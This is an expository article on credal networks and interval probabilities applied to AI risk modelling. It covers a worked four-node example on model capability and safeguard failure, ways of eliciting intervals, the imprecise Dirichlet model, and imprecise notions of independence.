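# Credal networks and interval probabilities in AI risk models

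## Bayesian networks and sets of probabilities

A credal network is a mathematical model of uncertainty that combines a graph of causes and effects with ranges of probability. It extends the Bayesian network, which analysts have used since the 1980s to break a complicated event into linked steps and calculate its probability from the probabilities of those steps. A Bayesian network requires an exact probability for every step, whereas a credal network accepts a set of probabilities, often an interval such as 0.2 to 0.6, and gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the event. This difference matters most when data are scarce, as they are for many steps in current AI risk models.

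### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is built on a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether an attack happens. An arrow from a "parent" to a "child" marks direct influence. Mauá and Cozman (2021), in *30 Years of Credal Networks*, draw such a graph for a 1951 United States intelligence estimate on a possible Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia. In it, a coup or the assassination of Tito, the Yugoslav leader, could lead to a change of regime. A change of regime affects the decision to invade, which in turn affects both the chance of an attack and the amount of hostile propaganda.

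Each node has a conditional probability table, with one row for every possible combination of its parents' values. The table for "attack" has a row for the case where Moscow has decided to invade and another for the case where it has not. The table for a node without parents has a single row.

What ties the tables together is an assumption about independence, the Markov condition: once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, no other variable carries further information about it, except those downstream of it. Propaganda is a clue to a coming attack, but only because both depend on the decision. Someone who already knew the decision would learn nothing more about the attack from the newspapers. Under this condition the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor from each table:

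P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For the three variables just mentioned, this factorisation reads

P(decision, attack, propaganda) = P(decision) × P(attack | decision) × P(propaganda | decision).

Three yes/no variables have eight joint outcomes, whose probabilities must sum to one, so a full description takes seven numbers. The network needs only five. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty yes/no variables have over a million joint outcomes, but a network in which no node has more than two parents needs at most eighty numbers. The probability of a single event is the sum of the products for all the joint outcomes in which it occurs.

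Eighty numbers are still a lot to know exactly, and the Yugoslav estimate illustrates the difficulty. Its key judgement was that an attack in 1951 was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

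### Credal sets and their bounds

Mauá and Cozman write the board's position as P(attack) ∈ [0.2, 0.8]. They describe the experts as unable to assert anything more precise, whereas in Kent's account each member had odds in mind and the interval spans their disagreement. On either account, no single number in the interval represents the board.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (De Bock, 2017), like most of the literature, also requires the set to be closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a smallest and a largest probability exist. In a convex set, any weighted average of two members is also a member. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. An event is most probable when its opposite is least probable,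 so its upper probability equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite. If the lower probability of an attack is 0.2, the upper probability of no attack is 0.8.

For a yes/no variable a credal set of this kind is simply an interval, and its extreme points, the distributions at its corners, are the two ends. With three or more values there is more to it. Fertig and Breese (2013), in *Interval Influence Diagrams*, work with a variable whose three values have probabilities of at least 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. These minimums add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The upper bounds are therefore 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, and the extreme points are the three distributions that give the whole 0.3 to one value:

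(0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7).

The probability that the variable takes its first or second value is at most 0.6, because the third value has a probability of at least 0.4 in every distribution in the set. Adding the upper bounds for the first two values gives 0.9, which no distribution in the set reaches. A credal set therefore contains more information than a list of separate intervals, and careless arithmetic on the intervals loses some of it.

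The vacuous credal set is the least precise because it contains every distribution. For a yes/no variable, it allows the probability of "yes" to be anything from 0 to 1.

A credal network is a Bayesian network with a credal set in place of each exact row of its probability tables. Rows can stay exact where the analyst has good figures, since an exact probability is a credal set with one member. *Credal Networks* (Cozman, 2012) takes a textbook network of five variables about a family and its dog and makes some of its inputs imprecise. For example, one probability of 0.6 becomes the interval from 0.5 to 0.7, while the four rows of another table stay exact. The local sets alone do not determine the joint set, because "independence" has several meanings for sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the strong extension, which multiplies the local distributions in every allowed combination.

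### Chance and lack of knowledge

A probability can represent chance variation or lack of knowledge, and the number alone does not show which. Risk analysts often call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A fair coin lands heads about half the time, but this uncertainty is aleatory, so studying the coin for longer will not help anyone predict the next toss. More evidence could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty.

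The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has shown roughly fifty heads in a hundred tosses and is known to be fair. The other has never been tossed and may have any bias at all. An analyst who must give one number will probably say 0.5 for both, whereas credal sets assign {0.5} to the fair coin and [0, 1] to the unknown one. Defenders of exact probabilities correctly point out that the two numbers respond differently to evidence, since a hundred past tosses make the first 0.5 hard to shift, while a single toss will move the second a good deal. But someone who receives only the number 0.5 cannot see this difference.

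Many real quantities involve both kinds of uncertainty. The encyclopedia also describes Daniel Ellsberg's urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, which is pure chance. The probability of drawing blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so could the probability of drawing yellow, because nobody knows the mix. Even if someone counted the marbles, the draw would still be a matter of chance. The two intervals are linked, because the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to exactly 2/3 in every distribution in the set.

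The members of such a set can be interpreted in more than one way. In the urn example, there is a correct proportion, and the set contains the candidates for it. De Bock similarly introduces the sets in a credal network as candidates for an ideal but unknown distribution. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, two of the main theorists of imprecise probability, insisted that a person's belief can also be indeterminate itself, with no correct number underlying it. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, but it is easier to define what makes an interval wrong under the first, because the true value can fall outside it.

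Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the ignorance extends beyond a few inputs. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects the driving forces, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or the value of the possible outcomes. A credal network addresses only the probabilities. Its graph is fixed, as in a Bayesian network, and if the graph omits a real dependence between variables, widening the intervals in the existing tables may not make up for it. The network also does not represent disagreement about how bad an outcome would be.

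### How networks with set-valued inputs arose

Artificial intelligence researchers avoided probability at first. Cozman quotes John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who complained in the 1960s that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities "is not ordinarily available". Researchers tried other formalisms, such as certainty factors and fuzzy logic, until Bayesian networks made probability practical in the 1980s. The complaint still applied to the networks' probability tables, however, and work on less precise inputs began almost at once. Fertig and Breese's 1989 paper (the online copy is dated 2013) attached lower bounds to every node of a network, for cases where probabilities were unavailable or where an analyst wanted to test how much a conclusion depended on them.

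Mauá and Cozman date the start of credal networks to about 1990, when María Teresa Lamata and Serafín Moral published a paper on dependence graphs with upper and lower probabilities. Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* followed in 1991 and gave the field its general theory and much of its vocabulary. Part of the theory's appeal was that it included several rival formalisms as special cases. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) argued that sets of probability measures are considerably more general than belief functions or possibility measures, two popular alternatives that cannot represent some common types of uncertainty. Cozman (2000), in *Credal networks*, set out a complete theory of graphs associated with convex sets of probabilities, aiming to match the flexibility of standard Bayesian networks.

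### A four-node example

A small network with four yes/no variables illustrates these ideas for AI risk. C is the event that an AI model can materially help an attacker, and F is the event that the model's safeguards fail. E is the event that an evaluation, a test of the model before release, flags the dangerous capability. H is serious harm. Arrows run from C to E and from both C and F to H. The numbers are invented for illustration.

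| Event | Condition | Interval | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: the model can materially help an attacker | none | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.4 |
| F: its safeguards fail | none | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.25 |
| E: an evaluation flags the capability | C holds | [0.7, 0.9] | 0.8 |
| E: an evaluation flags the capability | C does not hold | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.2 |
| H: serious harm | C and F both hold | [0.05, 0.2] | 0.125 |
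| H: serious harm | any other case | 0 | 0 |

Because every local set is an interval, the network is what *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013) calls an interval Bayesian network, a special kind of credal network. It is also what *Logical Credal Networks* (2021) calls "separately specified", because each row has its own set and a choice within one row does not restrict the choice in another. It would no longer be separately specified if, for example, the analyst knew that whoever gives a high figure for C also gives a high one for F.

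No arrow joins C and F, which means the model's capability is assumed to have no bearing on whether its safeguards hold. That assumption fails if a developer puts stronger safeguards on more capable models. The zero in the last row means that serious harm of the relevant kind never happens unless the model is capable and its safeguards fail, which is a very strong assumption. The variables also differ in kind. Uncertainty about C is lack of knowledge about a model that already exists, while H depends partly on what attackers will do, which they may not have decided yet.

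Suppose an analyst wants one number and puts the midpoint of each interval into the tables. The network is then an ordinary Bayesian network with the factorisation

P(C, F, E, H) = P(C) × P(F) × P(E | C) × P(H | C, F).

To get the probability of harm, the analyst adds up the products for every combination in which H happens. The evaluation drops out, because its two outcomes sum to one whatever the state of C, and nobody has yet observed its result. Every combination in which C or F is false contributes zero. One term is left:

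P(H) = 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.0125,

or one chance in eighty.

This figure has some justification. If the analyst puts a second-order distribution (a distribution over possible values) on each unknown probability, and the three distributions are independent and centred on the midpoints, then the average value of the product is exactly 0.0125. If the inputs are not independent, and a single degree of pessimism, equally likely to take any value, moves all three together from their low ends to their high ends, the average rises to 0.0165, about a third more. The choice of "middle" also matters. Many people think about small probabilities in ratios, and the natural middle of an interval is then its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its ends. The geometric means here are about 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1, and their product is about 0.007, little more than half of 0.0125.

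Using the midpoint of a probability interval is most misleading when the least is known. If nothing is known about a link, its interval is vacuous, [0, 1], and the midpoint contributes a factor of 0.5 to the product. If the analyst divides that link into two successive steps, both equally unknown, the product contains 0.5 × 0.5 instead, and the calculated risk falls by half without any new information.

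Somebody who sees only 0.0125 cannot tell whether it is based on long records or on guesses, which input is weakest, or whether anyone believes the inputs. The 0.4 for C might come from one evaluator with a handful of inconclusive tests. It might also be the midpoint between two groups of experts, one sure of 0.2 and the other of 0.6, who would both reject 0.4.

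## Where the intervals come from

The intervals in a credal network can come from experts, from records, or from a deliberate choice to treat an exact figure as uncertain, and the meaning of the network's output depends on the source. For example, a lower bound based on the odds an expert would accept in a bet does not mean the same thing as one calculated from a count of past cases.

### Ranges and comparisons from experts

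The most direct method is to ask an expert for the lowest and highest probability of an event, but the expert needs to know what "lowest" and "highest" mean. Researchers in imprecise probability often define them through bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the event happens. An expert with an exact probability of 0.4 would buy the ticket for anything under 40 cents and sell it for anything over. An expert with the interval [0.2, 0.6] would buy below 20 cents, sell above 60, and make no commitment in between.

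An expert may instead give a 90% range, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Such a range summarises a second-order distribution and cuts off its tails, so bounds calculated from it are not firm limits. If the unknown probabilities of C, F and H in the four-node example had independent 90% ranges, all three would lie inside them only about 73% of the time. This matters for AI risk models that take inputs from expert studies, such as SaferAI's models of cyberattacks.

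Rewarding forecasters for honest ranges is also hard. When forecasters give exact probabilities, a proper scoring rule can reward them, because it gives honest reports the best expected score. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) point out in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that these rules are inadequate when the forecast is a set of beliefs. Earlier researchers had proved impossibility results for deterministic scoring rules for such forecasts, and the paper proposes a framework to get around them.

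Comparisons can replace some of the numbers. Suppose an incident has one of three causes, and an expert says only that misuse is at least twice as likely as accident, and accident at least as likely as sabotage:

P(misuse) ≥ 2 × P(accident) and P(accident) ≥ P(sabotage).

The credal set that satisfies both constraints has three extreme points: (1, 0, 0), (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Misuse therefore has a probability of at least 1/2 and sabotage at most 1/4, although the expert never stated a probability. These endpoints follow from the two judgements, so the expert can revise a judgement if they seem wrong.

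Comparisons can also link different rows of a table. Mauá and Cozman describe qualitative probabilistic networks, which replace probabilities with constraints between them. One such constraint, positive additive synergy, requires two causes together to raise the probability of an effect by at least the sum of what each adds alone.

### Several experts

When several experts give exact but different answers, an analyst can average them or keep the span from lowest to highest. An average hides their disagreement, as the midpoint for C can. The span preserves it, but its endpoints are the opinions of the two most extreme experts. Adding an expert can widen the span but never narrow it, so a large panel tends to look more ignorant than a small one from the same profession.

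In *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data*, Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues (2026) simulated mineral surveys with known true probabilities and fitted a group of statistical models, each to a different resampling of the same survey. They then tested how well two measures ranked locations by how much a prediction would change with fresh data. The first was the span of the models' probabilities. The second, the standard measure, compares the uncertainty of the averaged prediction with the average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

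With five models, the span's rank correlation with the correct ordering was 0.475, against 0.416 for the standard measure. With ten models there was no clear difference, and with forty the standard measure did better, at 0.719 against 0.684. However, the span still did better at forty when the models were small neural networks. The span uses only the two most extreme answers, which may explain why it can fall behind the standard measure as the group grows.

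Neither measure can detect a mistake that the whole group shares. In an example from the paper, a survey never samples a barren granite next to an ore body, so the models all agree in wrongly extending the ore into the granite. Experts who have read the same few reports can also share a mistake, and the range of their answers will then be narrow.

### Language models as respondents

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompt language models for probability intervals in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. The prompt defines the lower probability of an answer as the smallest that the model considers plausible, and the upper as the largest that it considers defensible. A program repeats the request if the lower probabilities of the competing answers add up to more than 1. A second method collects exact probabilities from several models, or from several runs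 of one model, and uses the lowest and highest as the bounds.

In a controlled test, GPT-5-mini had to infer a rule for scrambling words from examples in the prompt. More examples reduced both its errors and the imprecision of its intervals, while its ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high. When the researchers added random noise to the examples instead, the imprecision barely changed. The imprecision therefore reflected lack of knowledge rather than chance, as it should. On the same task, the span of three models' answers predicted correctness much better than their average did.

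The gains on real questions were smaller. Yang and colleagues measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, intervals raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.73 to 0.79, but GPT-5 scored 0.86 with or without them. The span of repeated runs scored slightly higher for GPT-5, at 0.88. For Gemini on another set of questions, the span scored 0.60, below the 0.67 for ordinary confidence.

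These experiments test whether a model's imprecise answers tend to be wrong. They do not show that its interval for a risk input would contain the right value. For questions with several possible answers, imprecision was measured as one minus the sum of the lower probabilities, so it did not depend on the upper probabilities, which are often more important in a risk model. The questions also had known answers, whereas nobody knows the right answer for C. Until someone tests such intervals against observed frequencies, they are best treated as the opinion of one more expert with an unknown record.

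### Counts of past cases

Where records exist, an analyst can calculate the endpoints from them. The usual method is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley (1996) introduced with the problem of predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag of unknown contents. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which here works like s imaginary observations added to the real ones. If a share t of the imaginary observations are incidents, and n of the N real trials were incidents, the probability of an incident in the next trial is

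(n + s × t) / (N + s).

The imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and lets t take any value between 0 and 1. The two extremes give the bounds

lower = n / (N + s) and upper = (n + s) / (N + s).

For zero incidents in 100 trials with s = 2, the interval is [0, 2/102], or [0, 0.0196]. With no trials, it is [0/2, 2/2], or [0, 1], the vacuous interval. The width of the interval is s / (N + s), so it shrinks from 1 to about 0.02 over the hundred trials, whatever their results.

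Walley's main argument for the model was that an inference should not depend on how the analyst groups the possible outcomes. Suppose one of six marbles drawn so far was red. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary observation to each category. If the categories are "red" and "not red", the probability that the next marble is red is 2/8, but if they are "red", "blue" and "green", it is 2/9. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives [1/8, 3/8] in both cases.

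The main difficulty is the choice of s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes it as the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision. When s is close to zero, the bounds respond too quickly to data, and one incident in one trial makes the next incident almost certain. When s is very large, data hardly change the bounds. Bernard argues for s = 1 because the bounds then cover the results of several standard methods that conflict with each other. For eight successes in ten trials, various significance tests and Bayesian analyses put the support for a success rate of one half or less at values from 0.011 to 0.055, which are exactly the bounds for s = 1 and fall on both sides of the conventional threshold of 0.05.

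The arguments for s = 2 come mostly from variables with many categories, and Bernard considered the question unsettled. Antonucci (2008), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models*, reports that analysts usually choose a value between 1 and 2. After zero incidents the upper bound is roughly s / N, so moving from 1 to 2 nearly doubles it, from 0.0099 to 0.0196 in the example. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of categories.

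The upper bound is not a ceiling on the true incident rate. It is the highest average value of the rate under any of the priors in the set. If the true rate were exactly 0.0196, a run of 100 trials would still pass without an incident about 14% of the time. A hundred clean trials also reveal little about very rare events. With s = 1, Bernard's formulas put the probability that the true rate exceeds one in a thousand anywhere between 0 and 0.905. (The slides print this interval next to the opposite event, a rate of at most one in a thousand, for which the formulas give 0.095 to 1.)

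In a network, the method applies separately to each row of a table (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025, *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks*). N is the number of records in which the parents have that row's values. A database with thousands of records may contain only three in which a capable model's safeguards failed. If none of the three led to serious harm, the interval for the probability of serious harm in that row is [0, 0.4] with s = 2. If a combination of parent values never appears in the records, the interval is [0, 1].

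All of this assumes that past and future trials are alike, which is doubtful if the past trials are laboratory evaluations and the future ones are attempts by determined attackers. It also assumes that the records are correct. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) proves that if any outcome has a tiny chance of being recorded as any other, the bounds stay at [0, 1] no matter how much data is collected.

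### Doubt about a trusted table

Sometimes an analyst already has exact probabilities, from an earlier study or a single expert, but does not fully trust them. Epsilon-contamination mixes the trusted distribution with an arbitrary one. The trusted distribution gets weight 1 − ε and the arbitrary one gets weight ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If the trusted probability of an event is p, the interval is

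[(1 − ε) × p, (1 − ε) × p + ε].

With ε = 0.1, a trusted probability of 0.5 becomes [0.45, 0.55]. A trusted probability of 0.001 becomes [0.0009, 0.1009], whose upper bound is about a hundred times the original figure. For rare events, the upper bound therefore comes almost entirely from ε.

The imprecise Dirichlet model is a special case, because contaminating the observed frequency n / N with ε = s / (N + s) produces the same interval. An analyst can use this formula to judge whether a value of ε is reasonable, instead of choosing one only by how uneasy they feel. With s = 2, choosing ε = 0.1 treats the trusted table as if it were based on 18 observations, and ε = 0.01 treats it as if it were based on 198.

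Rocchi and colleagues instead use such intervals to protect privacy. When a network has been learned from private data, they replace its exact probabilities with intervals, which makes it harder for an outsider to work out whose records were used. The width of these intervals reflects a choice about privacy, and the owner of the data may know the exact figures.

### Gaps in the records

Intervals can also come from incomplete records. Suppose a register lists 100 attempted attacks, of which 10 caused harm, 80 did not, and 10 have no recorded outcome. The frequency of harm is 0.10 if none of the attacks with unrecorded outcomes caused harm and 0.20 if all of them did, so the interval is [0.10, 0.20]. The usual shortcut is to drop the incomplete records, which gives 10/90, or about 0.11. That is reasonable if the outcomes are missing by accident, but it understates the risk if victims tend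 not to report harm.

These endpoints bound the frequency in the register itself and require no prior. To predict the next case, the analyst must also allow for the limited number of records, which with s = 2 widens the interval to [10/102, 22/102], or about [0.098, 0.216]. More data would reduce this extra width, but not the width due to unrecorded outcomes. If a tenth of outcomes go unrecorded every year, the interval will never become narrower than 0.1.

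### Variables with three or more values

When a variable has three or more values, an expert can state inconsistent intervals. Suppose an incident can cause no harm, minor harm or serious harm. If an expert gives these outcomes lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is 1.1, so no distribution satisfies all three and the credal set is empty. In betting terms, the expert would pay up to $1.10 for three tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. Intervals "avoid sure loss" if at least one distribution satisfies them all.

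A less obvious fault is an endpoint that no distribution in the set can reach. The table gives an example.

| Outcome | Stated interval | Consistent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | [0.5, 0.7] | [0.5, 0.6] |
| Minor harm | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| Serious harm | [0.2, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.3] |

Serious harm cannot have a probability of 0.6, because the other two outcomes have a combined probability of at least 0.7. Antonucci gives the general condition, called reachability. Each upper bound plus the lower bounds of all the other values must be at most 1, and each lower bound plus the upper bounds of all the others must be at least 1. Tightening the intervals to meet this condition removes nothing from the credal set, but it shows the expert what the stated numbers imply. An expert who thinks serious harm could have a probability of 0.6 must reduce one of the other lower bounds. Intervals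 from the imprecise Dirichlet model always meet the condition.

### Separate and joint specification

A similar question is whether the rows of one table can vary independently. They can in the four-node example, which is separately specified. Under joint (or extensive) specification, the analyst lists whole tables and allows only those tables and their mixtures.

Suppose the example's intervals for the probability of a flag, [0.7, 0.9] for a capable model and [0.1, 0.3] for an incapable one, come from two experts. The first thinks the test flags too much and gives 0.9 and 0.3. The second thinks it flags too little and gives 0.7 and 0.1. Separate specification also allows the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), which neither expert proposed. This changes how strongly a flag can indicate capability. A flag is three times as likely for a capable model as for an incapable one according to the first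 expert, and seven times as likely according to the second. Under separate specification, the ratio can be anything from 2.3 to 9.

Missing data can also link rows, and Antonucci includes incomplete data among the reasons for using networks that are not separately specified. Suppose safeguards failed in 20 recorded cases, 4 of which led to harm, and held in another 20, none of which did. One further case led to harm, but nobody recorded whether the safeguards had failed. The frequencies of harm are then either 5/21 when safeguards failed and 0/20 when they held, or 4/20 and 1/21. Separate intervals for the two rows would also allow 5/21 together with 1/21, which counts the same incident twice.

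Separate specification is still the more common choice. It is easier to write down, and it can make the bounds too wide but not too narrow, because it only adds distributions to the set. An analyst can also rewrite separate rows as a list of whole tables, but Mauá and Cozman warn that the list may be exponentially longer. Ten rows with two endpoints each make 1,024 tables.

### The objection to exact endpoints

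A common objection to intervals is that they replace one unjustified number with two. If nobody can justify choosing 0.4 over 0.41, it is unclear how anyone could justify a lower bound of 0.2 over 0.21. Rounding adds to the doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how people and language models express uncertainty, observes that numbers can imply precision even though speakers often round them. Kent's colleagues, who gave odds of 20–80 and 80–20, were probably not distinguishing 20 from 22.

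One reply is that endpoints are easier to state safely. An exact probability can be too high or too low, but a lower bound is wrong only if it is too high. An expert who hesitates between 0.15 and 0.2 for the lower bound can state 0.15, and the interval will still contain every value the expert takes seriously. This is a good reason to round outwards slightly, but it sets no limit on the rounding, and an expert who keeps widening the interval will end at [0, 1].

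The objection also has less force against endpoints that are derived from other inputs. The bounds of the imprecise Dirichlet model follow from the counts and s, and those in the three-cause example follow from two comparisons. People can still dispute s, but it is a single, public number that applies to every row, and anyone can repeat the calculation with another value. A range that an expert simply states, or an ε that an analyst picks by feel, has no such support.

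Another response is to make the endpoints uncertain. In *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, Hibshman (2021) generalises credal sets to "confidences about confidences", adding sets of distributions over the members of the original set, and further levels above those. This removes the sharp edge at 0.2, but leaves the question of how to set the bounds at the next level. Hibshman also conjectures that, if the higher levels exclude nothing, the highest-order confidences converge on a uniform distribution over the original set. If that is right, the process ends in an exact second-order distribution, the kind of commitment intervals were supposed to avoid.

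An analyst can test a conclusion by moving the endpoints slightly and recalculating. If the conclusion holds when the upper probability of C is 0.6 but fails when it is 0.62, it depends on more precision than anyone can justify. Mixing different kinds of endpoints in one network is a harder problem. If the interval for C is the span of several opinions, the one for F comes from counts, and the one for H is a 90% range, the upper bound on the risk has no single interpretation, and moving the endpoints does not fix this.

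## Combining intervals under different meanings of independence

The analyst must decide what independence means before combining the local sets of a credal network into one joint set. With exact probabilities, two variables are independent under one standard definition if their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions, and under the other if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. These definitions are equivalent, apart from complications with events of probability zero. De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon explain in *Independent Natural Extension* that they are no longer equivalent when the probabilities are imprecise.

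### Four definitions

Two events from the four-node example illustrate how the definitions differ. C (the model is capable) has an interval of [0.2, 0.6], F (its safeguards fail) has an interval of [0.1, 0.4], and there is no arrow between them.

Complete independence requires P(C and F) = P(C) × P(F) for every distribution in the joint set. A set with this property is generally not convex. For example, one distribution in the set might have P(C) = 0.2 and P(F) = 0.1, so P(C and F) = 0.02, and another might have P(C) = 0.6 and P(F) = 0.4, so P(C and F) = 0.24. An equal mixture of the two has P(C) = 0.4, P(F) = 0.25 and P(C and F) = 0.13. The mixture is not in the set because 0.4 × 0.25 is 0.10, not 0.13.

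Strong independence requires only the extreme points of the joint set to satisfy the product rule, so the set can also contain mixtures of those points. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes it as the most commonly adopted concept, and Mauá and Cozman attribute its appeal to the many theories that require credal sets to be convex. De Bock prefers complete independence because it has a plain meaning, which is that one of the Bayesian networks in the set is right and nobody knows which. The choice hardly matters in practice, since both concepts give the same lower and upper probabilities for events.

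Epistemic irrelevance uses the definition of independence based on learning. C is epistemically irrelevant to F if the interval for F is [0.1, 0.4] whether the analyst knows that C is true, that it is false, or nothing about it. This condition applies to the set of distributions as a whole, so F can still depend on C in individual distributions. Suppose one team builds the safeguards for capable models and another builds those for weaker models, and the analyst knows only that each team's failure rate is between 0.1 and 0.4. Learning whether a model is capable does not change the interval for F, even though one team's rate may be 0.4 and the other's 0.1.

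Irrelevance is not symmetric. With the two teams, learning that a model is capable (C) does not change the interval for safeguard failure (F), but learning F widens the interval for C from [0.2, 0.6] to about [0.06, 0.86]. The upper bound comes from P(C) = 0.6 with failure rates of 0.4 for capable models and 0.1 for the others, which gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04), or about 0.86. The lower bound comes from P(C) = 0.2 with the two rates swapped, which gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.32), or about 0.06.

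De Bock defends this asymmetry with a chain in which smoking influences lung cancer and cancer influences a test result. Most people feel that reversing both arrows changes the graph's meaning, and under epistemic irrelevance it does, but in a Bayesian network the reversed graph makes the same independence assumptions.

Epistemic independence requires irrelevance in both directions, so it is symmetric, as are complete and strong independence. The 2014 paper *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* sets out how the concepts are related. Strong independence implies epistemic independence, which implies irrelevance, but neither implication holds in reverse.

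### The strong extension and the bounds on harm

The strong extension of a credal network is the set

convex hull of { P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ) },

where each factor can be any distribution in the credal set for its row. The convex hull consists of these products and all their weighted averages. Cozman (2013), in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, proved that this is the largest joint set in which every variable is strongly independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. Most earlier work had simply taken the formula as a definition.

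Mauá and Cozman prove that the extreme points of the strong extension are exactly the combinations of local extreme points, provided the network is separately specified and its local sets are closed and convex. Each extreme point is therefore an ordinary Bayesian network. The four-node example has five intervals with two ends each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 such networks. The zero in the last row of its table is exact, so it adds no choices.

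These 32 networks are enough to find the bounds on any event. If every local probability except one is fixed, the probability of the event is a straight-line function of the remaining one, so it is highest at one end of that interval and lowest at the other. Applying this to each interval in turn leads to a corner. The bounds on the probability of harm need even less work, because P(H) is the product P(C) × P(F) × P(H | C, F), which rises with each of its factors:

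lower bound: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

upper bound: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048.

The probability of serious harm is between one in a thousand and nearly one in twenty. The midpoint calculation gave 0.0125, about a quarter of the upper bound.

For other events, an extreme can come from setting one input high and another low. The probability that C and F are both true or both false is P(C) × P(F) + (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(F)). At the four corners it is 0.74, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.48. The lowest value, 0.42, comes from the high end for C and the low end for F.

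### Bounds without an independence assumption

Both bounds on harm depend on the missing arrow between C and F. If the analyst does not know how the two events are related, the Fréchet inequalities still limit the probability that both happen:

max(0, P(C) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(C and F) ≤ min(P(C), P(F)).

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) give a short proof of the limits on P(C and F) in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*. Two events cannot happen together more often than either one happens, so P(C and F) is at most the smaller of P(C) and P(F). The probability that at least one happens is P(C) + P(F) − P(C and F), which cannot exceed 1, so P(C and F) is at least P(C) + P(F) − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Some form of dependence attains each limit, so tighter bounds require further information.

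With the example's intervals, P(C and F) can be anything from 0 to 0.4. Multiplying by the interval for harm, [0.05, 0.2], bounds the overall probability of harm at [0, 0.08]. Harm is impossible if safeguards fail only on models that could not help an attacker. The upper bound uses P(C and F) = 0.4, which occurs if P(C) is 0.6, P(F) is 0.4, and safeguards fail only on capable models.

An analyst may know the direction of the dependence but not its strength. Under positive dependence, P(C and F) is at least P(C) × P(F), and under negative dependence it is at most that product. If developers put stronger safeguards on more capable models, the dependence is probably negative, which gives bounds on harm of [0, 0.048]. If greater capability also makes safeguards harder to maintain, the dependence may be positive, which gives bounds of [0.001, 0.08]. Assuming independence understates the upper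 bound only when the dependence is positive.

### How the meaning of independence changes the answer

*Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) compares the definitions using two urns of ten balls. The first urn has five red balls, two white and three of unknown colour. The second has three red, three white and four unknown. Someone draws one ball from each, and the question is whether the colours match. The table shows the results alongside those for the four-node example.

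| Assumption | The two balls match | C and F have the same value | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.08] |
| First epistemically irrelevant to second | [0.30, 0.70] | [0.30, 0.80] | [0.001, 0.048] |
| Epistemic independence | [0.32, 0.68] | [0.35, 0.76] | [0.001, 0.048] |
| Strong independence | [0.38, 0.62] | [0.42, 0.74] | [0.001, 0.048] |

The results in the second row come from the irrelevant natural extension, which is the largest joint set that fits the local intervals and the irrelevance judgement. If C is irrelevant to F, this set contains every joint distribution in which P(C) is in [0.2, 0.6] and both P(F | C) and P(F | not C) are in [0.1, 0.4]. It is the same set that the analyst would get by drawing an arrow from C to F and entering the same interval in both rows. The probability of F can now differ between the two cases, so C and F have the same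 value with a probability of up to

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80,

and as little as 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. Strong independence would require the same probability of F in both cases.

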